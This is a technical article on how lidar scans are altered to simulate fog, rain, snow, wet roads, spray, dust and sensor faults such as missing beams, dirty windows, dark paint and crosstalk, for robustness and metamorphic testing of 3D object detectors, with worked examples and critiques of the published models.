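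**Intensity is proportional to received power.** The HDL-64E adjusts its own gain by a method its manufacturer hasn't published, and its intensities always cover the full range from 0 to 255. To imitate this, Hahner and colleagues stretch the intensities back to the full range after adding fog, which undoes some of the dimming. For example, fog with $\alpha = 0.06$ reduces two points with an intensity of 100, one at 10 m and one at 30 m, to 30 and 2.7. If the brightest point left in the scan has an intensity of 60, stretching multiplies everything by 4.25 and raises the two points to 128 and 12. The nearer point is now brighter than it was in clear air. The detector's input keeps the contrast between near and far points, but not the overall loss of light.

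Manufacturers rarely publish the details that determine the overlap function $\xi$, so Hahner and colleagues assume that it rises linearly from 0 to 1, reaching 1 less than 2 m from the sensor. For most of the sensors that Rasshofer and colleagues considered, that distance was anywhere up to 10 m. That distance affects the fog's return far more than the object's, because the fog's return comes mainly from the first few metres. In the example with a visibility of 50 m, moving the start of the overlap from 1 m to 2 m cuts the fog's peak to about a third and increases the range at which fog replaces a point from 36 m to about 42 m.

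### Simpler fog models

Earlier work relied more on measurements in fog chambers, where researchers can control the visibility. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) tested four lidars in a fog chamber and recorded how fog disturbed each one. The fog model released in 2020 with the Seeing Through Fog dataset also drew on chamber measurements. Hahner and colleagues describe the model as a first approximation that aims only to reproduce results from a 30 m long chamber.

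By Kilic and colleagues' account, the 2020 model weakens each point by the same $e^{-2\alpha R}$ and then calculates the greatest range at which the sensor could still detect it:

$$R_{\max} = \frac{\ln(\text{SNR})}{2\alpha}, \qquad \text{SNR} = \frac{L + g}{n}$$

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, $L$ is the point's intensity, and $g$ and $n$ are gain and noise values fitted to the chamber data. The model scatters points from beyond this range uniformly at random.

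Kilic and colleagues object that gain should multiply a signal, not add to it. If $g$ is 20 times $n$, for instance, a surface that returns no light still has an SNR of 20. At a visibility of 50 m, the formula makes this surface detectable up to 25 m away. They also object to the even scattering of points, since droplets near the sensor return far more light than distant ones.

Hahner and colleagues compared the 2020 model with their own across seven densities of fog. Both models changed intensities in much the same way, but the 2020 model produced visible fog returns only when visibility was below 25 m, whereas real scans contain them in thinner fog. Both groups of critics were promoting a rival simulator, and the scans were compared by eye. The objection to the SNR formula is stronger evidence, because anyone can check it from the formula.

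Kilic and colleagues' own fog method models only the average loss of light. It omits backscatter because they reason that fog droplets are too small for any single one to return a stronger signal than an object. The method deletes a point if its received power, $\rho\, e^{-2\alpha R}/R^2$, falls below a threshold based on the sensor's maximum range, where $\rho$ is the point's recorded reflectivity. With a maximum range of 120 m and $\alpha = 0.06$, a point with $\rho = 0.2$ disappears beyond about 19 m, while one with $\rho = 1$ disappears beyond about 26 m. Unlike Hahner and colleagues' method, this one keeps points on bright surfaces at longer ranges than points on dull ones. It also adds a small random error to the range of each surviving point, which grows as the signal weakens.

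The choice of simulator affects which failures a metamorphic test can reveal. Deleting and blurring points mainly tests whether the detector still finds objects with less evidence. Hahner and colleagues' method also adds clusters of false points near the car, so it can test whether the detector mistakes fog for an obstacle.

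## Simulating rain and snow

Raindrops and snowflakes are much larger and much farther apart than fog droplets. Kilic and colleagues assume a laser beam that spreads by 3 milliradians, so it is 6 mm wide at 2 m, and its first 2 m contain about 19 cm³ of air. In fog with 100 droplets per cubic centimetre, that volume holds nearly 2,000 droplets, which a simulation can treat as a uniform haze. In rain of 10 mm/h, it holds 0.05 drops on average, so about 19 pulses in 20 hit no drop within 2 m, and the remaining one hits a drop that can be a third as wide as the beam. An average return from the rain would be too strong for the pulses that hit no drop and far too weak for the one that does.

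A raindrop or snowflake can block part of the lidar beam, which weakens the return from the object behind it, and can also produce a return of its own. If the sensor reports only the strongest return and the particle's is stronger than the object's, the scan gains a point in mid-air and loses one on the object. To reproduce this, a simulator has to place at least some of the particles individually.

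### The LISA rain model

Kilic and colleagues released LISA in 2021 and published it at ICASSP 2025, a signal-processing conference. LISA averages the loss of light over all the drops, as a fog model does, but randomly places the drops that could return a pulse. The user chooses a rain rate $q$ in millimetres per hour.

The drop sizes come from the Marshall–Palmer distribution, a standard formula for how many drops of each diameter a cubic metre of air contains. With the diameter $D$ in millimetres, its usual form is

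$$N(D) = 8000\, e^{-\Lambda D}, \qquad \Lambda = 4.1\, q^{-0.21}$$

In rain falling at 10 mm/h, a cubic metre of air contains about 2,800 drops wider than 0.05 mm, of which only 20 are wider than 2 mm. Heavier rain has more and larger drops.

LISA then calculates the attenuation coefficient $\alpha$ from these sizes and Mie theory, with the same integral as for fog. Kilic and colleagues check the result against an older formula, $\alpha = 1.45\, q^{0.64}$ decibels per kilometre, which predicts measured values to within 25%. At 10 mm/h the formula gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.0015 per metre, equivalent to a visibility of 2 km, so moderate rain dims a scan less than even light fog does.

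For each point with range $R$ and reflectivity $\rho$, LISA does the following:

1. It calculates how many drops wider than 0.05 mm lie in the beam, which it treats as a cone with the volume $\frac{\pi}{3} R \left(\frac{\Theta R}{2}\right)^2$, where $\Theta$ is the beam's spread. It rounds the answer up or down at random, so 52.6 drops become 53 in 60% of cases and 52 in the rest.
2. It gives each drop a random diameter from the distribution and a random distance $R_j = R\,u^{1/3}$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The cube root puts most drops towards the wide end of the cone. It discards any drop closer than the sensor's minimum range.
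3. It calculates the power returned by the object, $P_0$, and by each drop, $P_j$.
4. It compares $P_0$ and the strongest $P_j$ with the weakest power that the sensor can detect, $P_{\min} = 0.9/R_{\max}^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the sensor's maximum range. If both are too weak, it deletes the point. Otherwise, if the drop is stronger, it moves the point to the drop. If the object is stronger, it keeps the point, with the same dimming and random range error as in its fog method.

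The object's power is $P_0 = \rho\, e^{-2\alpha R}/R^2$, as in LISA's fog method, and a drop's power is

$$P_j = \frac{\rho_w\, e^{-2\alpha R_j}}{R_j^2} \min\!\left\{\left(\frac{D_j}{\Theta R_j}\right)^{2},\, 1\right\}$$

Here $\rho_w$ is 2%, the share of light that a water surface reflects when light hits it head-on. The last factor is the share of the beam's cross-section that the drop covers. The paper prints the exponent in step 2 as −1/3, but an implementation that used this value would put every drop behind the object.

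The range error has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_R = \frac{\Delta R}{\sqrt{2\,P_0/P_{\min}}}$$

For KITTI, Kilic and colleagues set $\Delta R$, the sensor's range accuracy, to 9 cm. A barely detectable point gets a typical error of about 6 cm, and points with stronger returns get smaller errors.

### A near and a far car in moderate rain

Suppose rain is falling at 10 mm/h and the sensor has the KITTI settings, with a maximum range of 120 m. One recorded point lies on a car 20 m away and another on a car 55 m away, and both have a reflectivity of 0.2. In clear air, the near point returns 8 times the minimum detectable power and the far point returns 1.06 times.

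The rain leaves 94% of the near point's power and 85% of the far point's, so they now return 7.5 and 0.9 times the minimum. Because the far point is now below the minimum, LISA deletes it unless a drop in the beam is bright enough to replace it.

The beam to the near car contains about 53 drops and the beam to the far car about 1,100, but hardly any of them return enough power to be detected. A drop covers less of the beam as the beam widens, so its return falls with the fourth power of distance. A drop 2 mm wide returns 28 times the minimum detectable power at 1.5 m, 1.7 times at 3 m and 0.2 times at 5 m.

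| What the beam meets | Point on the car at 20 m | Point on the car at 55 m |
|---|---|---|
| No bright drop | Kept, weakened to 94%, with a range error of about 2 cm | Lost |
| A 2 mm drop 3 m from the sensor | Kept, weakened to 94% | Moved to 3 m |
| A 2 mm drop 1.5 m from the sensor | Moved to 1.5 m | Moved to 1.5 m |

If the sensor ignores everything closer than 1 m, the formulas give a 0.4% chance that a drop replaces the near point and a 3% chance for the far point. The near car keeps nearly all its points, while the far car loses every point with this reflectivity.

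LISA can delete points from a recorded scan even when the simulated rain rate is almost zero. It sets its detection threshold so that a surface with a reflectivity of 0.9 is detectable up to 120 m, which means that a surface with a reflectivity of 0.2 is detectable only up to 57 m. If the real sensor detected a surface with a reflectivity of 0.2 at 70 m, LISA deletes that point at any rain rate. A tester who compares the rainy scan with the original recording would wrongly attribute these losses to the rain. Running LISA at a rain rate close to zero and using the output as the source scan would avoid this.

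LISA labels each output point as lost, scattered or original. A tester can use these labels to count the real points left on each car, which is necessary for a rule that sets a minimum number of points. Because the raindrops are random, two runs on the same scan at the same rain rate give different follow-up scans. If the detector misses a car in one run out of ten, an unlucky arrangement of drops may be the cause, but a miss in all ten runs suggests a weakness in the detector.

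### A simpler rain model, with much stronger rain

Goodin, Carruth and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Influence of Rain on LIDAR in ADAS*, use a model that needs only the rain rate and the sensor's maximum range (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems). Like LISA's fog method, it dims each point, deletes those that become too weak to detect and adds a random error to the range, without simulating individual drops. It calculates attenuation from the formula

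$$\alpha = 0.01\, q^{0.6} \text{ per metre}$$

Goodin and colleagues fitted the two constants to another team's measurements of how much rain reduced the intensities recorded by a 16-beam Velodyne lidar. At 10 mm/h the formula gives an $\alpha$ of 0.040, 27 times the value from the formula that Kilic and colleagues used as a check. The point on the near car keeps 20% of its power, compared with 94% in LISA. Surfaces with a reflectivity of 0.2 disappear beyond 23 m, compared with 52 m in LISA.

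Kilic and colleagues argue that the simpler model exaggerates the effect of rain. A formula that matches measured attenuation to within 25% can't be wrong by a factor of 27, so the fit to recorded intensities probably includes something besides attenuation in the air, possibly the effect of rain wetting the surfaces in the scene. If a wet wall reflects less light back to the sensor than a dry one, a fit that doesn't account for this will overestimate attenuation.

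The range error is also too large for the data it is based on. Goodin and colleagues report that almost all the measured errors were below 2% of the range, but in all but the lightest rain their model uses 2% as the standard deviation of a normal distribution, so about a third of the simulated errors are larger than that. For a car 30 m away, the standard deviation is 60 cm, enough to spread the points from the car's flat rear over more than a metre in depth.

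These differences greatly affect a detector's accuracy. Kilic and colleagues tested PV-RCNN on KITTI scans with both kinds of simulated rain, drawing the rain rates from the same distribution. Its AP for cars of medium difficulty was 79.40 on the clear scans, 56.31 with LISA and 18.20 with the simpler model. A report that a detector "failed in rain of 10 mm/h" is therefore incomplete unless it also names the rain model.

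The simulated rain in that experiment was also severe. Kilic and colleagues drew rain rates from an exponential distribution with a parameter of 0.05, which implies an average of 20 mm/h and 29% of scans above 25 mm/h. Goodin and colleagues note that natural rain rarely exceeds 25 mm/h.

Even very strong attenuation doesn't always stop a system from finding a nearby obstacle. Goodin and colleagues simulated a car driving towards a concrete barrier 1 m tall and 2 m wide, and detected the barrier with a simple algorithm that groups neighbouring points. The number of points in each scan fell sharply as the rain increased, but the distance at which the algorithm first found the barrier didn't change until the rate reached 17 mm/h. At 45 mm/h, that distance was only 6 m shorter. The lidar's resolution already limited the algorithm to fairly short distances, where the sensor still detected most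 points in the rain. A neural network might respond differently, because it also uses intensity and the shape of the point cloud.

The two models also differ in how they treat false points. Goodin and colleagues left out returns from drops because earlier studies had found them very unlikely with modern automotive lidars. But Assembly's *Engineers Study How Rain Affects Lidar Sensors* quotes Valentina Donzella of the University of Warwick, who says that a drop close to the sensor can reflect enough light to register as an object. Both views can be right. In the example above, a drop replaces the point on the near car in only 0.4% of pulses, but at that rate a scan of 100,000 points would contain 400 false ones.

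LISA's estimate of false points is uncertain because it assumes the beam has no width where it leaves the sensor. A real beam leaves through a lens, so it is wider near the sensor than LISA assumes. It would meet more drops there, but each drop would cover a smaller share of the beam and return a weaker pulse. Teufel, Volk and colleagues (2022) instead fit the parameters of their rain, snow and fog models to real lidar scans.

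### Snowflakes in the plane of each beam

LISA simulates snow in much the same way as rain, with different particle sizes. It dims every point according to distance and treats each flake separately, so a flake that blocks half the beam doesn't weaken the object's return any further. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022) calculate the blocking directly in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, and change a point only if at least one flake lies in its beam.

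The method first creates a separate pattern of flakes for each of the sensor's 64 lasers. As the sensor turns, a laser sweeps out a surface that the method treats as a flat disc, with a radius of 80 m. The total area of flakes on the disc is

$$A_{\text{snow}} = \frac{r_s}{\rho_{\text{snow}}\, v_s}\, A_{\text{disc}}$$

Here $r_s$ is the snowfall rate, measured as the depth of water the snow would form if melted, $v_s$ is the speed at which the flakes fall, and $\rho_{\text{snow}}$ is their density relative to water. If snow a tenth as dense as water falls at a rate of 1 mm/h and a speed of 1.6 m/s, the two-hectare disc contains about 350 cm² of flakes.

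The method adds random flakes, which can't overlap, until it reaches this total. Each flake is a sphere at a random position, with a diameter drawn from an exponential distribution. The disc usually cuts through a flake off-centre, so the method also picks a random offset and uses the smaller circle where the disc and the sphere meet.

Because the formula divides the snowfall rate by the falling speed, the rate alone doesn't determine how much snow is in the air. Hahner and colleagues published settings that include snow falling at 0.5 mm/h and 2 m/s, and at 1.5 mm/h and 0.4 m/s. The second setting has three times the snowfall rate of the first, but 15 times as much snow in the air. A tester who defines light, moderate and heavy snow should specify both the rate and the falling speed.

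To compare their method with LISA, which takes a rain rate as input, Hahner and colleagues convert between the two rates. Their supplement gives the exponent in the conversion as 3/2 in one place and 2/3 in another. The values in their table of settings match 3/2.

For each recorded point, the method finds the flakes in the beam between the sensor and the object and sorts them by distance. A flake that covers an angle $\theta_j$ takes up the share $\theta_j/\Theta$ of the beam. Near flakes can hide parts of those behind them, and whatever the flakes don't cover, $\theta_0/\Theta$, reaches the object. The peak heights of the returns from the flake and the object are then

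$$P_j = C_A P_0\, \frac{\rho_s\, \xi(R_j)}{R_j^2}\, \frac{\theta_j}{\Theta}, \qquad P_{\text{object}} = C_A P_0\, \frac{\rho_0\, \xi(R_0)}{R_0^2}\, \frac{\theta_0}{\Theta}$$

In these formulas, $P_0$ is again the power of the outgoing pulse, $\rho_0$ is the reflectivity of the object, and $\rho_s$ is that of snow, which Hahner and colleagues set to 0.9. The other symbols are the same as in the fog model. Each return is a hump about 3 m long, so the returns from two flakes less than 3 m apart overlap. The method adds all the humps and places the point at the highest peak of the sum.

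Suppose a flake 3 mm wide is 4 m from the sensor, in front of a car 20 m away with a reflectivity of 0.2. At 4 m the beam is 12 mm wide, so the flake takes up a quarter of it. Under the formulas, the flake's return is about 37 times as strong as the car's, so the method moves the point to the flake. If the same flake is 15 m away, it takes up 7% of the beam and its return is weaker than the car's, so the point stays on the car with 93% of its original power.

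Like the fog method, the snowfall step can weaken or move a point but never deletes one.

The published algorithm departs from the formulas in how it sets the pulse strength. For the object, it calculates the strength from the recorded intensity, as in the 2021 fog method, but for flakes it uses the highest intensity that the laser's channel can report. A flake therefore replaces a point on a dark coat more easily than one on a number plate. In the fog method, the intensity cancelled out, so points on both disappeared at the same distance.

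The flat disc exaggerates the effect of a single flake. A flake 3 mm wide in a round beam 12 mm wide covers a quarter of the beam's width but only a sixteenth of its area, and LISA would use the smaller figure. A thin disc also hits fewer flakes than a round beam would, so the average loss of light can still be right. However, the simulation concentrates this loss on fewer pulses and changes each one more.

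Hahner and colleagues also report that the simulation can take several seconds per scan. At 3 seconds each, applying three levels of snow to the 3,769 validation scans of KITTI would take more than nine hours on one processor. Their code, *LiDAR snow sim* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022), includes ready-made flake patterns to save some of this work. They tested it only on the Seeing Through Fog dataset and warn that other datasets require changes to the code, partly because the method uses each laser's factory calibration to recover the raw signal from the recorded intensity.

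### A film of water on the road

Snow and rain also leave water on the road. A wet road reflects some of the laser light forwards, away from the sensor, so the road's return becomes weaker and may disappear. In more than 35% of the scans in Seeing Through Fog, a road sensor measured at least 0.05 mm of water, which Hahner and colleagues say is enough to change the intensity of the ground points significantly.

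The wet-ground model first finds the road. It takes the points roughly at road height, between 10 and 70 m ahead and within 3 m to either side, and fits a plane to them with RANSAC, a method that tries many random subsets of the points and ignores outliers. The plane gives the angle at which each pulse hits the road.

The model then follows the light through the film. Some of it enters the water, reflects off the asphalt and leaves again, while some bounces back down from the underside of the water's surface and hits the asphalt a second time, and so on. Adding up all these bounces gives

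$$T_{\text{total}} = \frac{T_{\text{air}}\, \rho_0\, T_{\text{water}}}{1 - \rho_0 R_{\text{water}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{air}}$ is the share of light that enters the film, $T_{\text{water}}$ the share that gets out, $R_{\text{water}}$ the share that reflects back down, and $\rho_0$ the reflectivity of the dry asphalt. The first three depend on the angle of the pulse and follow from the Fresnel equations, which describe how light divides at the boundary between two materials.

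The loss grows quickly with distance because the pulse hits the road at a shallower angle. For a sensor 1.55 m above asphalt that reflects 20% of the light, $T_{\text{total}}$ is about 54% of the dry reflectivity at 10 m, 24% at 20 m and 6% at 50 m.

These figures assume that water covers the asphalt completely. The model takes a weighted average of the wet and dry reflections. The weight of the wet reflection is the depth of the water divided by the depth of the road's texture, which Hahner and colleagues set to 1.2 mm, so a film 0.6 mm deep gives the two reflections equal weight. Finally, the model estimates from the scan how the noise floor, the weakest intensity that the sensor can distinguish from noise, changes with range. It deletes every ground point whose intensity is now below this floor.

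Removing ground points removes no information about the cars on the road, so a metamorphic test could require the detector to find the same objects at any water depth. With the published settings, however, the model treats every point within 0.5 m of the fitted plane as road, which can include tyres, the lower part of a bumper and a pedestrian's legs. To change only the road, a tester can reduce this distance or, if the scans have labels, leave the points inside the labelled boxes unchanged.

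### Spray and dust

Rain and snowfall models spread their particles evenly around the sensor. Road spray instead forms a dense plume behind a moving vehicle, and its size depends on the vehicle's speed and the depth of the water on the road. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) describes experiments with a machine that produces repeatable spray. The spray created a plume of false points in the lidar scans, which led detection algorithms to report ghost objects. Berk, Dura and colleagues (2019), in *A Stochastic Physical Simulation Framework to Quantify the Effect of Rainfall*, leave road spray out of their rain model and call it an unsolved problem.

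Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator*, model spray in a virtual driving environment. Water leaves a tyre in four ways, but the underside of the car and the mudguards stop two of them. The model covers the other two, which are the water that the tread picks up and throws backwards and the wave that the tyre pushes out to the side. The volume of water from the tread per second is

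$$V = K\, b\, v\, h$$

where $K$ is the share of the tyre's width taken up by grooves, $b$ the width of the tyre, $v$ the speed of the car and $h$ the depth of water in the grooves. For a tyre 20 cm wide with $K = 0.3$ and 1 mm of water in its grooves, a speed of 25 m/s gives 1.5 litres per second. Yang and colleagues assume droplets 1 mm wide, so a single tyre would release nearly 3 million of them every second. To reduce the computation, they simulate droplets in groups of ten and remove each group when it hits something, when it is more than 75 m from the sensor or after 1.5 seconds. Wind, gravity and the turbulent air behind the car move the droplets in the meantime.

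Yang and colleagues argue that altering recorded scans can't reproduce moving effects such as spray. In their simulator, a tester could record the same virtual scene with and without spray and use the two recordings as the source and follow-up scans. Both scans would be simulated, so the result would also depend on how realistic the virtual cars and streets are. However, *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023) describes two methods that do add spray to recorded scans, one based on measurements of real spray and a slower one that uses a physics engine.

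Dust also forms local clouds. Lian, Sun and colleagues model dust in *LIDAR Point Cloud Augmentation for Dusty Weather Based on a Physical Simulation*, using a pulse of finite length and a beam that widens with distance. LISA treats the pulse as instantaneous, so it misses the combined return from an uneven cloud of particles, as Kilic and colleagues acknowledge.

Tests in smoke give some indication of how well a fog model works for such clouds. In *Physically-Based LiDAR Smoke Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues trained detectors on different simulations and tested how well they detected cars in real smoke. In heavy smoke, PV-RCNN's AP was 35.34 without any simulated data, 38.76 after training with the 2021 fog method and 44.49 after training with a smoke model based on fluid dynamics. For PointPillars, the fog method reduced AP from 10.58 to 7.34, while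 the smoke model increased it to 26.98.

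## Simulating lost beams, lower resolution and other sensor faults

A scan can also get worse in clear air. A laser can fail, dirt can cover the sensor's window, another car's lidar can interfere, or the manufacturer can switch to a cheaper sensor. These faults are easier to simulate than weather, because most of the transformations only delete or move points. Kong and colleagues include five of them in their benchmark, with these settings for KITTI:

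| Transformation | Fault it stands for | Change to the scan, from light to heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Beam missing | Dust or insects on the sensor | Deletes every point on randomly chosen beams |
| Cross-sensor | A sensor with lower resolution | Deletes whole beams, then half of the remaining points |
| Incomplete echo | Dark paint | Deletes 75%, 85% or 95% of the points on vehicles |
| Crosstalk | Interference from another lidar | Moves 0.6%, 0.8% or 1% of the points a long way |
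| Motion blur | Movement of the sensor | Moves every point at random, typically by 4, 8 or 10 cm along each axis |

Kong and colleagues write that their rules follow either physical principles or engineering experience. The fog, snow and wet-ground rules come from physical models. The five transformations above mostly use physics only to describe the fault. Their percentages are rules of thumb that aren't based on measurements of paint, dirt or interference. Only the loss of resolution has effects that a tester can work out from the sensor's geometry.

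### How many rows of points a car keeps

A car of height $h$ at range $R$ meets about

$$n \approx \frac{\arctan(h/R)}{\Delta}$$

beams, where $\Delta$ is the angle between neighbouring beams. A car 1.5 m tall at 50 m spans about 1.7°, so it meets about four beams if they are 0.4° apart. Keeping every second beam leaves two rows of points on the car, and keeping every fourth leaves about one.

In the earlier example, the rear of such a car had about 40 points. Keeping only every fourth beam and every second point along it leaves about five, all in one row. The row shows how far away the car is and roughly how wide, but gives little information about its height. At 50 m, beams 1.6° apart are 1.4 m apart vertically, while a vertical error of 27 cm is enough to lower the IoU of a box 1.5 m tall below 0.7. The detector has to place the box using the surrounding ground and the usual size of a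 car.

Quadrupling the spacing reduces the number of rows on a car as much as quadrupling the car's distance, so a car 12 m away in the thinned scan has as many rows as one 48 m away in the original. If the detector finds nearly all cars at 48 m in the source scans, the tester can fairly expect it to find nearly all cars at 12 m in the thinned ones, where each row has more points.

The calculation assumes that the remaining beams are evenly spaced. The beam-missing transformation chooses them at random, so a car keeps the same number of rows on average but can also lose all of them:

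| Beams kept out of 64 | Rows left on a car that had four, evenly spaced | Chance that random removal leaves none |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 2 | 6% |
| 16 | 1 | 31% |

With 16 beams left, nearly a third of cars at 50 m would have no points, so the test needs a minimum number of remaining points per car.

### Failed lasers and dirty windows

Deleting whole beams simulates a failed laser well. In *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) delete up to 19 of KITTI's 64 beams and give laser malfunction as one reason. KITTI doesn't record which beam a point came from, so they calculate each point's vertical angle, divide the range of angles into equal bins and delete whole bins. If the real beams are unevenly spaced, one bin may contain two beams and another none. Because a failed laser stays failed, a tester who alters a whole drive should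 remove the same beams from every scan.

The same benchmark has a transformation named "beam_del", which deletes individual points at random but leaves some on every row. At its highest setting it removes a third of the scan. Deleting 19 layers, each a complete row of points, removes slightly less (30%) but lowers detectors' AP for cars more (by 5.9 points on average, compared with 2.2). Reports of "missing beams" tests therefore need to state whether the tester deleted individual points or whole layers.

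Deleting points is less suitable for simulating dirt. Kong and colleagues describe dust and insects that collect in front of the sensor and stay until someone cleans it, but they illustrate the fault with a cloud of dust in the air between the sensor and its target. Such a cloud can return its own echo, which deleting points doesn't reproduce.

The effect of dirt on the sensor depends on whether the window turns with the lasers. If it does, the dirt stays in front of the same lasers for the whole turn, and removing their beams is a reasonable approximation. If the lasers spin behind a fixed window, the dirt blocks them only while they point towards it. A patch 2 cm wide on a round housing with a radius of 5 cm covers about 23° of the turn. If the patch is tall enough to cover every beam, the sensor loses all points in a sector that is 20 m wide at a distance of 50 m, including every car inside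 it, but keeps all points elsewhere.

The sector covers 6% of the sensor's rotation. Deleting 6% of the beams at random means deleting four out of 64, and the chance that these are exactly the four that hit a particular car is about one in 635,000. Beam removal deletes a small share of the points on many objects, whereas a dirty patch deletes all the points on a few, so a detector could pass one test and fail the other.

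To simulate a patch of dirt on the sensor window, a tester can delete all points within a chosen range of horizontal angles. The metamorphic relation should exclude objects inside that sector and require the detector to find all the others in the same places. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Yu, 2023) lists a limited field of view as one of two lidar faults in a study of detectors that also use cameras. The similar "cutout" transformation that Li and colleagues use picks random points and deletes the 100 points nearest to each. This leaves holes at particular places in the scene, whereas dirt on the window removes everything in its direction, both near and far.

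### A thinned scan and a real 16-beam scan

The cross-sensor transformation imitates a cheaper sensor by removing beams and then keeping half of the remaining points at equal intervals. This reproduces the lower density, but the points still come from the original sensor.

A real 16-beam sensor has its own beam angles, which a thinned 64-beam scan may not reproduce. Keeping every fourth beam of a 64-beam sensor with a spacing of 0.4° gives 16 beams that are 1.6° apart and cover 24°. A manufacturer might instead spread 16 beams over 30°, which puts them 2° apart. A car 1.5 m tall at 50 m spans about 1.7°, so about one such car in seven would fall between two of the manufacturer's beams and receive no points, while at least one beam in the thinned scan would always hit it. If the manufacturer also centres the field of view on the horizon, half the beams point upwards and fewer reach the road.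 Selecting beams from the original scan cannot add measurements outside its field of view.

*ReaLiTy and LADS* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026) lists several other differences between sensors, including how much each beam spreads, how much energy the laser emits and how the sensor calibrates its intensity readings. Because the return from a surface falls with the square of distance, a sensor that emits half the energy but is otherwise identical can detect a given surface only 71% as far away. If the original sensor could detect the surface at up to 120 m, the lower-energy sensor would lose it beyond 85 m, but the thinned scan would still contain points on it between 85 and 120 m.

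Thinning also leaves every intensity unchanged. A detector that learned to associate certain intensities with number plates or road markings can still rely on them in the thinned scan, although the new sensor might report different values for the same surfaces. Anand and colleagues use a neural network to convert intensities from one sensor's scale to another's without moving the points. A tester could combine this with thinning, but the result would still lack the new sensor's beam angles.

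There is little evidence on how much these differences matter. Kong and colleagues show a 64-beam scan reduced to 32 beams next to a scan from a real 32-beam sensor, but they don't measure how similar the two are. Anand and colleagues also compare their converted intensities with real ones by eye, and they point out that existing datasets don't record the same scene with different sensors. A direct check would need a 64-beam and a 32-beam sensor on one car. The tester could reduce the 64-beam scans to 32 beams, run the detector on these and on the real 32-beam scans, and see whether it misses the same objects.

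Until someone does this, failing on a thinned scan is good evidence that the detector depends on dense data, but passing is weaker evidence that it would work with a particular 16-beam sensor.

### Beams dropped or beams kept

The *Robo3D* paper is ambiguous about how many beams it removes. It defines $m$ as the number of beams to drop and sets it to 48, 32 and 16 for KITTI and Waymo, but elsewhere it lists settings in order from light to heavy. Taken literally, this would mean that the light fault leaves only 16 of 64 beams and the heavy one leaves 48.

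The numbers probably count the beams kept, because the two lists of beams fall as severity increases, while the settings for all the other transformations rise. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), a similar benchmark for networks that label individual points, explicitly reduces scans "to 32" and "to 16" beams, but this supports the reading only by analogy. The main page of the code repository by Kong, Liu and colleagues repeats the benchmark's scores but omits the beam settings. The generation scripts or the published KITTI scans should resolve the question, since anyone can count the beams in a scan from the light set.

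Most results are the same whether the settings give the number of beams dropped or the number kept. Dropping 48, 32 and 16 of 64 beams leaves 16, 32 and 48, so both readings produce the same three kinds of scan, with the light and heavy labels swapped. The corruption error and resilience rate combine all three levels, so their values for KITTI and Waymo don't depend on the order. The same is true for nuScenes, where the beam-missing settings are 24, 16 and 8 of 32.

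The cross-sensor settings for nuScenes are the exception. They are 24, 16 and 12, which could be the number of beams kept or the number removed, leaving 8, 16 and 20. The ambiguity also matters when someone reports results for one severity level or copies the settings into another test. Testers can avoid it by stating how many beams remain.

### Dark paint

Kong and colleagues show a real scan in which a black car returned almost no points. To simulate this, they delete a random 75%, 85% or 95% of the points on vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles. They don't delete any points on pedestrians, including those in dark clothes.

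The rule deletes the same share of points at every distance. A car with 1,000 points at 10 m keeps 250, 150 or 50, depending on the setting, while a car with 40 points at 50 m keeps 10, 6 or 2. The heavy setting is a reasonable test for the near car, but it leaves too few points on the far car for us to learn much about the detector.

In clear air, the greatest range at which a sensor can detect a surface grows with the square root of the surface's reflectivity. With the threshold that Kilic and colleagues set for KITTI, a surface with a reflectivity of 0.2 is detectable up to 57 m and one with a reflectivity of 0.05 up to 28 m. Repainting a car to lower its reflectivity from 0.2 to 0.05 would therefore remove hardly any points at 20 m and nearly all of them at 50 m. Points on the number plate and lights would disappear later, as they do in fog. Random deletion instead leaves points scattered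 over the whole body, which preserves more of the car's outline.

A tester could model the paint more closely by multiplying the intensity of each point on the car by the ratio of the new reflectivity to the old (here, one quarter), then deleting the points that fall below the detection threshold. Unlike the published rule, this would also lower the intensities of the remaining points.

Li and colleagues also treat dark paint as a cause of lost points, but they remove groups of neighbouring points from an object instead of isolated ones. They also list dark paint as a possible cause of noisy positions, because a weak return is harder to time accurately.

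Both the rule and the physical version require knowing which points belong to a vehicle. For KITTI, Kong and colleagues take this from the labelled boxes. A metamorphic test without labels can instead use the detector's boxes from the source scan. Vehicles that the detector missed in that scan would keep their original paint, but the test doesn't check those vehicles.

### Interference and other displaced points

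A lidar can register a pulse from another lidar as its own echo. If the other pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, the sensor records a point 15 m away, regardless of what is there. Whether the pulse arrives directly or after reflecting off a surface, the false point lies in the direction the sensor was pointing, because the interference changes only the timing and therefore the range.

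Kong and colleagues simulate crosstalk by choosing a small share of the points and adding a random offset:

$$\hat{p} = p + \xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_c^2)$$

Here $p$ contains a point's three coordinates and its intensity, and $\xi$ contains a separate random number for each, so the offset can move a point off the line of sight, which real interference wouldn't do. Taken literally, the formula also adds noise of the same size to the coordinates and the intensity. KITTI stores intensity on a scale from 0 to 1, so an offset large enough to move a point by several metres would push most intensities outside that range. The published settings list the share of points but not $\sigma_c$, so another team can't reproduce the transformation from the paper alone.

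The false points are also in the wrong places. Kong and colleagues say that interference tends to produce points at middle distances between the sensors, but their rule scatters the false points around existing points throughout the scan. A closer imitation would multiply each chosen point's three coordinates by the same factor, which changes its range but keeps its direction.

Even the heavy setting for KITTI moves only 1% of the points. A car with 40 points loses 0.4 of a point on average, so the detector should still find it. The harder part of the test is ignoring the false points. A scan of 100,000 points would contain about 1,000 of them. The nuScenes settings are much stronger, at 3%, 7% and 12%, so "heavy" means a different amount of interference in each dataset.

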